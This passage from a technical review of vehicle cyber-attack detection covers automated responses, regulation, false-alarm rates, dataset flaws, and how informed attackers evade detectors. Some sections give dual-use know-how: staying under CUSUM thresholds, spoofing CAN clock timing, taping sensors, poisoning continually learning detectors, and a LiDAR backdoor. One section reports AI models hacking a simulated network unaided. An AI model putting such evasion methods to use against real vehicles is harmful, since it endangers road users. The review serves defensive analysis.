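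In their own tests, Hamad and colleagues found that speed never changed the choice of response. They explain that both attacks already had high scores, and they expect speed to matter more for milder attacks or if the weights change.

### Checking the choice and trying again

REACT may choose a response that is impossible for the car, such as replacing a camera's data with a second camera's when the car has only one. It checks each choice, removes any that are impossible from the list, and picks again. This inner loop always ends because "no action" is always possible.

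Checking which responses are possible before choosing one would avoid failed picks, but it would take longer than choosing first when the first pick is usually possible. The team puts the break-even point at a 50% chance that the first pick works. This holds only if choosing takes about as long as checking. If choosing takes much longer, the first pick must work more often for choosing first to save time.

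An outer loop tests whether the response worked. After a set time, REACT runs the detector again. If the attack continues, REACT lowers each of the response's benefit scores by one step (from 100 to 10, for example) and chooses again. If the attack has stopped, REACT restores any scores it had lowered and randomly varies the weights by up to 20% to make its next choice harder for an attacker to predict. In the camera case, this variation never changed the choice. The highest-benefit method picked safe mode every time because no other response scored nearly as high.

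Hamad and colleagues ran the prototype on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer. They consider its 1.5 GHz processor comparable to high-performance chips in cars. The slowest method took about 30 milliseconds on average to choose a response, during which a car at 100 km/h travels less than a metre. Compiling the list of possible responses took about 4 milliseconds. The program used 11 to 19 megabytes of memory, depending on the method.

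These figures show that choosing a response need not cause much delay, but they don't include the time needed to carry it out, which may be far longer. Guardauto, for example, needed more than four seconds to start a backup component from scratch. The REACT team never carried out a response on a vehicle. They marked every choice as impossible to see the order in which REACT ranked its options. To test the outer loop, they declared all responses successful in one set of runs and unsuccessful in another. It is still unknown whether REACT's choices would make a moving car safer.

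Where to install such a system is also unsettled. A system in the central gateway can monitor the whole car, but if an attacker disables it, the car loses its only means of choosing a response. Putting a copy in every control unit avoids this problem, but each unit then needs enough computing power, and the copies need a common protocol to coordinate their responses.

### The assumption that the detector is right

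REACT treats the detector as a trusted component that needs no "additional false-positive handling". This assumption matters because the cost rule compares the response with the full impact of the reported attack, even if the alarm is false. If a false alarm reports tampered camera images at 70 km/h, the impact is 210, the same as in a real attack, and the car enters safe mode.

The outer loop could make matters worse. If the false alarm comes from a lasting condition, such as a crosswind that the motion model omits, safe mode won't remove it and the detector will raise the alarm again. REACT will then treat its response as failed and try another. In the tests with unsuccessful responses, later choices had lower benefits and higher costs, so a persistent false alarm could lead the car through a series of increasingly disruptive measures.

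Multiplying the impact by the probability that the alarm is correct would help here, and it would also improve Shafiq and colleagues' risk score. At a probability of 30%, roughly the figure for RACCON at its most sensitive settings, an impact of 210 would fall to 63, and the rule would exclude any response with a cost of 63 or more. The car would have to start with something mild, such as comparing the camera's readings with the radar's.

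### What the law requires

The main law on attack monitoring is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Manufacturers must comply with it to get a vehicle type approved in countries that apply it. In the European Union, it has covered all new vehicles since July 2024.

The regulation requires manufacturers to have processes to monitor for, detect and respond to attacks. The monitoring must be continual, cover vehicles already on the road, and be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs while respecting the privacy of owners and drivers. The vehicle itself needs measures to detect and prevent attacks and to provide data for investigating them. Manufacturers must report the results of their monitoring at least once a year, and the authority can withdraw their certificate if the reporting or response is inadequate.

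The regulation requires manufacturers to mitigate threats "within a reasonable timeframe". It sets no limit in seconds and does not require the car to choose its own response. A manufacturer might satisfy it with software that responds in milliseconds, or with an operations centre that issues an update weeks later, if the authority finds that delay reasonable.

The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that these requirements map closely to ISO/SAE 21434, the engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity. The standard covers the whole life of a vehicle, from risk analysis during design to incident response on the road. In the standard, incident response means planning remedies and updates. Hamad and colleagues note that it relies on vehicles sharing information about the incident, and they expect manufacturers to use operations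 centres for this. The legal duties therefore give manufacturers a strong reason to build an operations centre but much less reason to build something like REACT.

Rules specifically for automated driving are close to taking effect. In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved two parallel texts, a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185. They require manufacturers to have audited safety management systems and to monitor and report how automated vehicles perform on the road, according to UN News (2026). The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe drafts that relied more on this monitoring and on a safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe) than on pass-or-fail tests.

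The new rules go further than Regulation No. 155 in assigning the decision. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes two kinds of automated driving. One depends on a "fallback user", who must take over on request. The system has to check that this person is ready, and if nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state. The other has no fallback user. These rules cover safe driving in general. For cybersecurity, the framework follows the principles of Regulation No. 155, so a manufacturer still has to decide which alarms justify a stop.

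As of December 2026, Regulation No. 185 is not in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

The parallel global regulation has no direct legal force. Each signatory is expected to begin incorporating some or all of it into national law but may give notice that it cannot, according to *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The United States has started work on its own performance requirements for automated driving, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). China told a UN working group in January 2026 that its national regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed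 provisions, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

In May 2026, Germany asked what happens to vehicle safety if a manufacturer ceases operations and can't fulfil its duties after sale. GlobalAutoRegs lists the question among the papers for a UN session. If a car sent its alarms to that manufacturer, nobody would answer them. An on-board response would still work, but nobody would update it for new attacks.

### How robotaxi companies use remote staff

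Robotaxi companies have published information about remote staff mostly in relation to confusing road scenes, not attacks. Under the arrangement Waymo described in 2024, a car can contact a remote worker for help when it meets an unclear situation. The worker may mark a lane as closed or propose a path, but the car's software evaluates the suggestion and keeps control of the driving.

This division helps security because an attacker who took over a remote worker's computer could mislead the car but not steer it directly, and the car could reject a path that its own sensors showed to be blocked. If the driving software itself were compromised, however, it could ignore good advice. Stopping the car remotely would then require a command channel that bypasses the driving software, and an attacker could try to use that channel too.

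The arrangement also depends on having enough staff. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled many traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The incident was not an attack. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests rose so sharply that some cars waited too long for an answer. The company suspended its service and later changed its software to give the cars more information about power cuts.

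If 500 cars request help at once, each request takes 30 seconds and 25 people are on duty, the last car waits nearly 10 minutes. A false alarm in software shared by the whole fleet could cause a similar surge, as could an attack designed to raise the same alarm in many cars.

### When the response does more harm than the attack

An automatic stop can injure people even when the software is trying to reach a safer place. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall report, the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. An attacker who falsifies sensor data can mislead a car just as badly, although this incident was not an attack either. LD3 stops the car in its lane instead of pulling over, but another vehicle could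 then hit it from behind.

Whether a stop is worth that risk depends on how likely the alarm is to be correct. Suppose an attack would cause a crash half the time if the car did nothing, while an emergency stop on a motorway always defeats the attack but causes a crash 1% of the time. Stopping is then safer only if the alarm has more than a 2% chance of being correct. Even a good detector may fall short of that, because attacks on any one car are so rare. If slowing gently caused a crash only 0.1% of the time and defeated the attack just as well, the break-even point would fall to 0.2%. This arithmetic favours graded responses such as RAIL's, although slowing gently would in practice defeat fewer attacks.

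An attacker may also want to trigger the response. *An autonomous vehicle in a connected environment*, a 2024 case study by Hutzler, Klaudel and colleagues, modelled a partly automated car and the services it connects to. Experts assigned a cost to breaking each protection, and software searched for the lowest-cost route to each target. Without monitoring, an attacker on the internet could reach the brake control at a cost of 80. The team then added monitors to three programs that pass data between the car and the outside world. If the monitor on either of the two most critical programs detected an attack, the car cut off all outside communication. This raised the cost of reaching the brake control to between 105 and 110, depending on the route, but an attacker could trigger the cut-off at a cost of only 50.

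The defence thus made the most dangerous attack harder but created an easier one. That is a good trade if losing the connection is only a nuisance. The study's hypothetical company policy accepted attacks that disturb the driver if they cost at least 40, but required a cost of at least 80 for sabotage of the driver-assistance system. An attack that cuts the connection at a cost of 50 would therefore be acceptable if classed as a disturbance but not as sabotage. For a robotaxi that relied on remote help, it would be much closer to sabotage. Experts estimated these costs on an abstract scale rather than from observed attacks, so the comparison is more informative than the exact numbers.

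Isolating a car from the network may stop an intruder, but it also prevents the operations centre from investigating and a remote worker from helping. Before it disconnects, the car should therefore have a way to continue or stop safely without either of them. Ideally, it would keep a separate, very limited channel for status messages.

Other responses are easy to provoke because they depend on outside signals. A misleading patch on the road can make LD3 stop the car, and a V2X filter that discards suspicious messages may also discard a genuine warning. The attacker gains least when the response barely changes the driving, as when RACCON replaces a doubtful radio message with its own measurement. REACT's benefit scores leave out what an attacker might gain by provoking a response. If they included it, safe mode would look less attractive in the camera case.

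The harm grows when many cars respond at once. In August 2023, about ten Cruise robotaxis stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise blamed poor wireless connections caused by a large music festival. This was not an attack either, but it shows that remote help can fail for many cars in one area at the same time. An ambulance can usually get round one stopped car, but ten in neighbouring streets may leave it no way through.

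On-board software cannot easily prevent this, because it receives only its own car's alarms. Twenty cars that pass the same spoofing device could all stop within a minute, and each stop could be reasonable on its own. An operations centre can see the pattern and reroute later cars, or stagger the stops so that junctions stay clear. Of the three, only the operations centre could also recognise a malicious update spreading through the fleet, in which case stopping many cars may be the right response.

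That makes a fleet-wide stop order both necessary and dangerous. The UNECE regulation lists abuse of privileges by staff, attacks through back-end servers and manipulation of remote functions as threats. A company could require two people to approve any order that affects many cars, and limit how many cars can stop in one area. The extra minute for approval is acceptable only if each car can handle the first seconds by itself.

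## Whether an attacker who knows the detector can evade it

Every detector that compares a prediction with a measurement has to tolerate some disagreement, because sensors are noisy even when no one is attacking them. Sceptics argue that this tolerance always lets an attacker who knows how the detector works avoid an alarm by keeping the false signal small. Defenders accept that some attacks will go undetected, but they think engineers can make the effects too small to matter. For example, if an attacker pushes a car 10 centimetres off its line without raising an alarm, the car is still safely in its lane.

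### Measuring the harm possible without an alarm

The sceptics' premise that an attacker who knows the detector can evade it follows from the CUSUM rule, under which residuals that stay below the drift parameter never add up to an alarm. A more sensitive detector forces the attacker to use a smaller false signal but still raises no alarm. The detection rate against this attacker is zero at every setting, so that rate can't be used to compare detectors.

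*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposes measuring the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time. It calculates this deviation for each detection threshold and plots it against the average time between false alarms. The better of two detectors permits less harm for the same number of false alarms. Vehicle research has been slow to adopt this measure. In 2021, Akowuah and Kong still listed evaluation metrics among the field's critical challenges.

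The harm from a small false signal depends mostly on whether its effect accumulates. Suppose an attack makes a car's speed reading wrong by 0.5 metres per second, which is too small an error for the detector to flag. If the car calculates its position from speed alone, the position error reaches 30 metres after 60 seconds. If an independent source corrects the position every second, the error never exceeds 0.5 metres.

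The correction must come from a source the attacker does not control, and that source's own error adds to the total position error. A source accurate to 0.3 metres would limit the total to about 0.8 metres.

The decision rule also affects how quickly an attacker can add error without raising an alarm. Suppose a detector checks ten positions a second and starts each prediction from the latest reported position. With a simple threshold of 1 metre, an attacker can add almost a metre of error per reading, or almost 10 metres every second. With CUSUM and a drift parameter of 0.2 metres, the attacker can use up the alarm threshold once, but after that can add only 0.2 metres per reading, or 2 metres every second. That is still far too much for a car, so the prediction also needs to start from a position the attacker has not altered.

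### Water tanks, drones and rovers

Urbina and colleagues tested these ideas on a room-sized water treatment plant. Their first detector, which combined a simple linear model with CUSUM, caught every ordinary attack they tried on the water's acidity. They then assumed an attacker who knew the model and thresholds completely. This attacker needed less than 3 minutes to make the water acidic enough to damage the plant's filters when the detector used a more detailed linear model, and more than 5 minutes when it used the best nonlinear model. The team found that no model could keep the acidity within safe limits indefinitely against this attacker.

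A second test supports the defenders. The attacker tried to overflow a tank by making its level sensor read too low, which required an error of 0.3 metres. CUSUM limited undetected attacks to smaller errors at a setting that gave one false alarm about every 170 minutes. A simple threshold could prevent the overflow only at settings that gave many false alarms. The 170-minute figure comes from eight hours of normal operation, so it rests on roughly three false alarms. At that rate, a robotaxi driving ten hours a day would have three or four false alarms a day from one signal.

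Two other findings apply to cars. In data from a working water utility, a model that predicted one signal with the help of a closely related one limited what an attacker could do undetected, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two. In a simulated power grid, the control software cancelled the lasting effect of an undetected attack on an actuator by increasing its correction for as long as a sensor that had not been tampered with showed an error. A car's lane-keeping software could cancel a small false steering bias in the same way, but not if the attack falsified the lane sensor's readings instead.

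SAVIOR leaves out attackers who control every sensor and actuator. Such an attacker can report exactly what the model predicts, so no detector setting helps.

In *Out of Control*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019) extended the question to vehicles by attacking drones and rovers protected by two kinds of motion monitor. One was the control-invariant design, which had caught every attack in its inventors' tests. The attacks relied on malicious code already running on the vehicle, which is more access than a roadside spoofer has. But the attacker needed little expertise, because software could learn a vehicle's model and thresholds from five to seven missions.

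Small false readings pushed a real drone 8 metres off course on a 50-metre mission and a real rover 9 metres off course on a 36-metre mission, and neither of the two monitors running raised an alarm. On a simulated 5-kilometre mission, the deviation exceeded 100 metres. Dash and colleagues describe the deviation as growing almost in proportion to distance, but their figures suggest slower growth, since the deviation was already 30 metres on a 100-metre mission. Short delays in sensor data also went undetected and made the rover's mission take over 50% longer.

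These monitors had very loose limits. The rover's monitor let 60 to 82 degrees of error build up in the estimated roll angle within about two and a half seconds before raising an alarm. When Dash and colleagues simulated a drone with a limit of only 5.6 degrees, its deviation over 50 metres fell to 4 metres, which is an improvement but still wider than a traffic lane.

Some of the tolerance existed only because the models fitted badly when a drone changed from steady flight to landing. A fixed threshold has to allow for the largest model error in a journey, and an attacker can wait for the moment when that error occurs. Dash and colleagues therefore suggested thresholds that change with the type of manoeuvre, but they did not test them.

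Adaptive detectors for cars adjust their sensitivity to the level of danger, but an attacker who knows this can exploit the periods of low sensitivity. Raising the drift parameter from 0.2 to 0.8 on an empty road gives the attacker four times as much room to add error undetected, and any error that builds up will still be present when traffic appears. The recovery-guaranteed detector by Xu and colleagues handles this better because it bases its threshold on how much undetected error the car could still recover from.

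A control system can also limit the harm without waiting for an alarm. *PID-Piper*, by Dash, Li and colleagues, presents a recovery method for robotic vehicles that completed 83% of missions under attack with no crashes. An earlier method completed 13% and crashed or stalled in 37%. The paper reports that its method also limits stealthy attacks, but the 83% figure doesn't measure how much harm those attacks can still do.

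### Imitating a control unit's clock

On the CAN bus, an attacker who knows the detector can imitate the legitimate sender's timing. Clock fingerprinting identifies a unit by the timing of its messages, which depends on its quartz crystal. Another unit cannot copy the crystal, but its software can adjust when it sends messages, and the detector measures only when they arrive.

*Cloaking the Clock* (2017) describes an attack that exploits this gap by imitating the two features that Cho and Shin's detector uses, the clock's apparent speed and the correlation between messages. A follow-up, *Shape of the Cloak* (2018), gives a mathematical model of how likely the imitation is to succeed against two clock-based detectors.

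This weakness applies to any detector that infers a physical property from something the attacker can adjust. *SoK*, Bulusu's 2025 review of resilience in computer-controlled machinery, warns of a similar problem with noise, where attackers have produced disturbances that statistically resemble the errors a filter expects. Voltage is harder to imitate in software than timing, so a monitor that used both would force the attacker to imitate both at once.

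Checks of file fingerprints and message signatures are pass-or-fail, so an attacker can't evade them by staying below a threshold. An attacker who knows the detector has to bypass these checks, for example by using a control unit that is authorised to sign messages.

### Making the camera and LiDAR agree

An attacker who knows that a detector checks for disagreement between sensors tries to keep their data consistent. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a LiDAR attack that stays consistent with the camera image and that evaded three defences built to counter LiDAR spoofing.

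*What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) reports that attacks on the camera alone did little harm because the fusion software relied mainly on LiDAR for distance, which also made LiDAR attacks especially dangerous. Monitoring for mismatches between the two sensors, and combining objects that each sensor had tracked separately, significantly reduced the attacks' success.

The most recent work is less encouraging, although much of it is untested on the road. *Cross-Modal Phantom* simulated matching camera and LiDAR objects digitally instead of aiming equipment at real sensors, so the experiment did not require keeping two false signals aligned on a moving car. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* concludes that sensor fusion and consistency checks reduce, but do not remove, the weakness to attacks that use a fixed pattern to create false motion.

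Two accurate readings can still mislead a car if they were taken at different times. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* that fusion depends on precise synchronisation, which an attacker can disturb. If a car approaches a stationary object at 20 metres per second and its LiDAR data arrive 0.1 seconds late, the object appears 2 metres too far away. A cross-check must therefore verify the time of each reading as well as its content.

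Weather also affects how much harm an attacker can do without being detected. *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving* (2026) models how rain alters LiDAR returns and predicts when checks based on physics or on consistency over time will fail. A limit on undetected harm measured in dry weather may therefore not hold in rain.

In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, writes that the attacker covers a car's LiDAR or camera with a particular kind of tape. The attacker has to touch the car, but Laskov notes that both sensors are accessible from outside and that few owners would check them for tape.

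Cross-checking the camera against the LiDAR should reveal the attack if the attacker tapes only one sensor, but it can fail if they tape both. If tape turned the camera's view by 2 degrees, an object 40 metres ahead would appear about 1.4 metres to one side, and its position would not match the reading from an untouched LiDAR. If tape turned both views by the same angle, the two readings would match, and the car would need a map, radar or its own motion to detect the error.

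Tape may also be harder to detect than a laser because it is in place before the journey begins, so no reading suddenly jumps. Software that automatically corrects small misalignments between sensors might correct for the shift caused by the tape as if it were ordinary wear. A robotaxi company can reduce the risk cheaply by inspecting the sensors whenever a car returns to its depot, but a private car may go months without an inspection.

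### Which detectors have faced an informed attacker

The table compares published tests of the main detectors covered so far.

| Detector | Did the attack aim to avoid this detector? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control invariants and Kalman-filter monitors | Yes | Drones and rovers moved metres off course without an alarm |
| Clock fingerprints on CAN | Yes | Software can imitate the clock |
| LD3 (lane comparison) | Yes, by calculation | Up to 1.29 metres of undetected drift |
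| PercepGuard (movement and label) | Yes | 73 to 99% detected in its own tests, 2.8% in later drone tests |
| GPS-IDS (satellite spoofing) | No | Large, obvious jumps in position and speed |
| RAIL (combined risk score) | No | Attacks repeated on a fixed schedule |
| Shafiq and colleagues' CAN risk score | No | Attacks from an existing public recording |
| Medam's V2X filter | No test of any kind | None |

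Some of the detectors with the worst-looking results are those that researchers have examined most carefully. Shafiq and colleagues' perfect score on 4,200 sequences cannot be compared with PercepGuard's 73%, because nobody designed the recorded attacks in those sequences to evade Shafiq and colleagues' detector. RAIL would be an obvious target for such an attack, since a steering anomaly alone cannot trigger it.

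Nagata and colleagues come closer to a fair test. Their inertial check detected LiDAR spoofing, including a new attack they had developed. But they designed that attack to mislead LiDAR scan matching, not to evade the inertial check. An attacker who knew about the check would shift the vehicle's estimated position slowly enough to stay within the inertial sensors' normal error. A buyer would want to know how much drift such an attack could cause.

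### Detectors that keep learning

A detector that never changes will gradually stop matching its car's behaviour. Tyres wear, clock crystals age, and a software update can alter the timing of hundreds of messages. New attacks also appear that were not in the training data. A detector that keeps learning in service can adjust to these changes without engineers retraining it from scratch. One common method, elastic weight consolidation, resists changes to the parts of a neural network that mattered most for earlier training, so that learning a new attack does not erase what the network learned about old ones.

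An attacker can teach a detector to accept an attack if the detector learns from new, unlabeled data and treats everything that raised no alarm as normal. Serag and colleagues warned of this for voltage monitors on the CAN bus.

An attacker can gradually shift a simple detector's baseline without raising an alarm. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when a reading is more than 1 unit from its baseline, and after each reading within that limit it moves the baseline 1% of the way towards the reading. An attacker who keeps every reading 0.9 units above the current baseline raises it by 0.009 units each time. At ten readings a second, the baseline rises by 5.4 units in a minute, and the detector then accepts readings more than five times its threshold away from the true value.

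Elastic weight consolidation would slow this process but not stop it, because it protects old knowledge without checking whether new data are clean. A stronger defence is to keep a fixed copy of the original baseline and limit how far the working baseline can move from it. With a limit of 0.5 units in the example, the detector would never accept a reading more than 1.5 units from the original baseline. However, a sensor whose normal readings shift by more than that will need a technician.

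Engineers can also test each update against a stored set of known attacks before the car uses it. This would catch a general loss of sensitivity but not a backdoor, which leaves the detector working normally until a particular trigger appears. *Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) describes a backdoor of this kind for software that recognises objects in LiDAR data. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals and changes no labels in the training data, so a search for wrong labels would miss the backdoor. The attack targeted a perception model, but a detector trained on data from the road would be vulnerable in the same way.

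### What a fleet can and cannot filter out

Learning from a whole fleet makes it harder for one car to corrupt the detector. Usually, each car trains its own copy and sends the changes to a server, which combines them. One car's influence depends heavily on how the server does this. If 99 cars send an increase of 1 for a setting and a compromised car sends an increase of 1,000, the average is about 11, but the median is still 1. Taking the median, or discarding extreme values before averaging, is called robust aggregation.

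Taking the median of the cars' proposed values works well against a few extreme values but less well against many moderate ones. Suppose 30 cars in 100 are compromised and all propose values slightly above those of the honest cars. The median then falls near the 72nd percentile of the honest values, a little over half a standard deviation too high. Over many rounds, such shifts could add up unless the honest cars' data corrected them.

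Robust aggregation cannot help once a majority of vehicles send false data. An attacker could create that majority by registering many fake vehicles or compromising an update that every car installs. Robust aggregation also cannot protect cars if the server that combines the data is compromised. It may even discard accurate data from the few cars that have driven in snow or encountered a new attack, because their data will look like outliers.

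*Plug-and-Play Reweighting for Resilient Collaborative Decision-Making in Connected Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly objects that, when vehicles share what their sensors detect, methods that look for consensus assume that the car's own observations, or those of its neighbours, are reliable. For fleet learning, the equivalent safeguard would be a small group of closely supervised test cars whose data the manufacturer trusts more than data from other cars.

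### Whether expert knowledge is still a barrier

Evading a detector has usually required someone who understands vehicle dynamics, embedded software and statistics. Dash and colleagues automated part of that work in 2019, and AI models may now be able to do much of the rest.

The strongest recent evidence comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models. It reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had not planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

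The target was not a vehicle, no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The missing security team matters most here because the result shows that a model can find a way in, but not whether it can stay hidden from an active defender.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) suggests that AI models' skills at exploitation and evasion are developing at different speeds. The security company found that GPT-6 Astra consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, though not in fully hardened ones. It scored 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

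For a self-driving car, the closest equivalent to the simulated network is the manufacturer's or operator's own servers. An attacker who controlled those servers might send commands or updates that the car accepts as genuine, and would not need to evade a motion monitor until the car began to move wrongly. A model can help plan an attack on the car's sensors, but a person must still follow the car with a transmitter, aim a laser or apply tape.

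Safeguards on public models offer some protection, but users can remove them from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In 2025, open-weight models lagged behind the best models by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks. AISI measured a narrower gap in 2026 but cautioned that this does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

Manufacturers can use the same models to search for attacks that their own detectors miss and to measure the harm those attacks could still cause. They would be unwise to rely on keeping thresholds secret, because a car model stays on the road for a decade or more and anyone who buys one can study its detector for as long as they like.

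## What false alarms, delay and computing load cost

Most cars will probably never meet any of these attackers, but a monitor runs on every journey, so its drawbacks mainly affect ordinary driving. A false alarm can slow or stop a car that isn't under attack. If the detector waits for more evidence, the car travels farther before it responds. The detector may also compete with the driving software for processor time.

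### False alarms across a fleet

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny in a paper can be unworkable on the road because a car checks its signals so often. If a robotaxi company runs 3,000 cars for 15 hours a day and each car makes 10 checks a second, the fleet makes 1.62 billion checks a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would then produce 162,000 false alarms a day, or 54 per car. To limit false alarms to one per 1,000 driving hours, the rate could be no higher than one in 36 million checks.

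The last column below assumes that an analyst spends five minutes on each alarm.

| False-alarm rate per check | False alarms per car | False alarms in the fleet per day | Analysts' time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,400 a day | 16.2 million | 1.35 million hours |
| 0.01% | 54 a day | 162,000 | 13,500 hours |
| 1 in a million | About one every 2 days | 1,620 | 135 hours |
| About 3 in 100 million | One every 67 days | 45 | Under 4 hours |

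At 0.01%, the company would need almost 1,700 analysts working eight-hour shifts, while at the lowest rate one person could do the work in a morning. The target applies to the whole car, so if a car has 20 detectors, each can raise only one false alarm in 20,000 hours.

These figures treat the checks as independent, so every false result counts as a separate alarm. But real errors come in runs. A 5-second crosswind can cause 50 false results in a row, which passengers would notice as a single incident. The number of separate incidents may therefore be much lower than the figures in the table.

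Clustering also makes it less effective to wait for three positive results in a row before raising the alarm. If errors were independent, the wait would cut 162,000 false alarms a day to about one every 20 months. But if each false positive had a 50% chance of repeating at the next check, about 40,000 a day would remain. The wait would also delay every genuine alarm by 0.2 seconds.

### Why most alarms are false

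When attacks are rare, even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the company's detector meets the target of one false alarm per 1,000 hours and catches every attack, and one of the 3,000 cars is attacked each day. The company receives 45 false alarms and one real alarm a day, so about 2% of alarms are correct. With one attack a month, the share falls below 0.1%. In the motorway example given earlier, an emergency stop was worth its risk only if the chance of a real attack was above 2%, and slowing gently only if it was above 0.2%.

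Stefan Axelsson described this problem for intrusion detection in 2000 as the *base-rate fallacy*. *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* (Hegde, Reddy and Sheelavant, 2026) uses a detector that compares the timing and content of each kind of CAN message with that message's own normal values. In one recording from a real car, an attacker forced the engine-temperature reading to its maximum. The detector caught every window (a short run of messages) that contained the attack and wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the normal ones. Yet its F1 score was 0.265, which implies that about 85% of its alarms were false, because only roughly one window in 230 contained an attack. On public roads, the proportion would be far lower.

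In attacks on particular signals, the detector wrongly flagged 2 to 5% of normal windows. At ten windows a second, even a 2% rate produces a false alarm every 5 seconds on average. *Towards Practical Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* describes high false-alarm rates as a significant obstacle to using current car detectors and proposes two new rules based on attack-free traffic.

Engineers can also write exceptions for the most frequent alarms. This works quickly, but each exception may hide a real attack, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. A milder response reduces the disruption from each false alarm but doesn't eliminate it. RAIL, for example, lost more than a quarter of its speed in simulation when nothing discouraged it from intervening too often.

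### What a few hours without a false alarm can prove

A short test without a false alarm reveals little about the true rate. If false alarms occur at random, *λ* times an hour on average, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is:

e<sup>−*λT*</sup>

If false alarms occur at a rate of *λ* an hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours falls to 5% when *λT* is about 3. A test of *T* hours without a false alarm therefore shows only that the rate is below about 3/*T* an hour, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

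The CrySyS dataset, from a laboratory in Budapest, contains just over 2.5 hours of normal driving. A detector that raised no false alarms on it could still have a true rate of up to about 1.2 an hour, or 18 in a robotaxi's 15-hour day. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's ROAD dataset has about 3 hours of normal traffic, which lowers that upper limit only to 1 an hour.

By the rule of three, a detector must run for 3,000 hours without a false alarm to demonstrate a false alarm rate no higher than one per 1,000 hours. A single test car driving 15 hours a day would need 200 days. The fleet of 3,000 cars could collect those hours in one hour by running the detector silently, without letting it affect the driving. However, the rule assumes that later driving resembles the test, and one dry afternoon in one city would include no snow, night driving or new software version.

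### Near-perfect scores on easy data

Many of the best detection rates come from the Car-Hacking Dataset, whose attacks are very easy to find. The dataset, from the Hacking and Countermeasure Research Lab (HCRL), contains CAN traffic from a Hyundai Sonata. The attacks flood the bus, inject random messages, or falsify the gear or the engine speed. Shafiq and colleagues got their perfect score on 4,200 sequences from this dataset.

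Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, describe a flaw in what they consider probably the most widely used source of CAN data. The car stood still during the attacks but was moving in the recordings of normal traffic, so a model could score well by learning to tell a parked car from a moving one.

The attacks are also easy to detect. According to Hegde and colleagues, a simple rule that checks for an unknown identifier, an identifier that dominates the traffic, or a byte that never changes reaches an F1 above 0.99 on all four. A neural network with the same score may therefore have learned nothing beyond what this rule checks.

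Lazeski, Zohner and colleagues tested this suspicion in *On the Real-World Applicability of Automotive CAN Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026). They trained decision trees, whose rules a person can read, on several common datasets. The trees tended to rely on statistical quirks of each dataset instead of meaningful signs of an attack. They call the result preliminary, and it covers only detectors that judge each message separately.

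ROAD is harder because its targeted attacks reuse identifiers that the car normally sends. In some versions, the genuine messages were also removed afterwards to imitate a masquerade. The attacks had real effects on the car. *ATHENA* (2025), which presents a detector based on the physical behaviour of vehicles, describes one in which four different false wheel speeds make the car roll to a stop, usually leaving the driver unable to accelerate until the car restarts. But ROAD contains only about 30 minutes of attacks, all on one car running on rollers, so it lacks real traffic and weather.

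Koltai and colleagues ran five detectors on seven public datasets, training them only on normal traffic. The table gives results for three of them. One learns which message values normally occur together, another learns the usual order of identifiers, and the third draws a boundary around normal traffic statistics. The second figure in each cell is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 100% for perfect detection and 0% when alarms have no relation to attacks.

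| Data | Value combinations: F1 / MCC | Message order: F1 / MCC | Traffic statistics: F1 / MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCRL Car-Hacking (Hyundai Sonata) | 98.8% / 97.9% | 69.2% / 46.9% | 98.4% / 96.3% |
| ROAD | 68.1% / 27.0% | 63.3% / 11.6% | 96.3% / 93.3% |
| DAGA (Volvo V40) | 94.7% / 56.2% | 99.9% / 99.6% | 97.8% / 10.1% |
| Opel Astra | 30.4% / 0.2% | 30.1% / 19.2% | 79.2% / 80.8% |
| Renault Clio | 88.9% / 88.4% | 23.1% / 22.0% | 85.3% / 85.3% |

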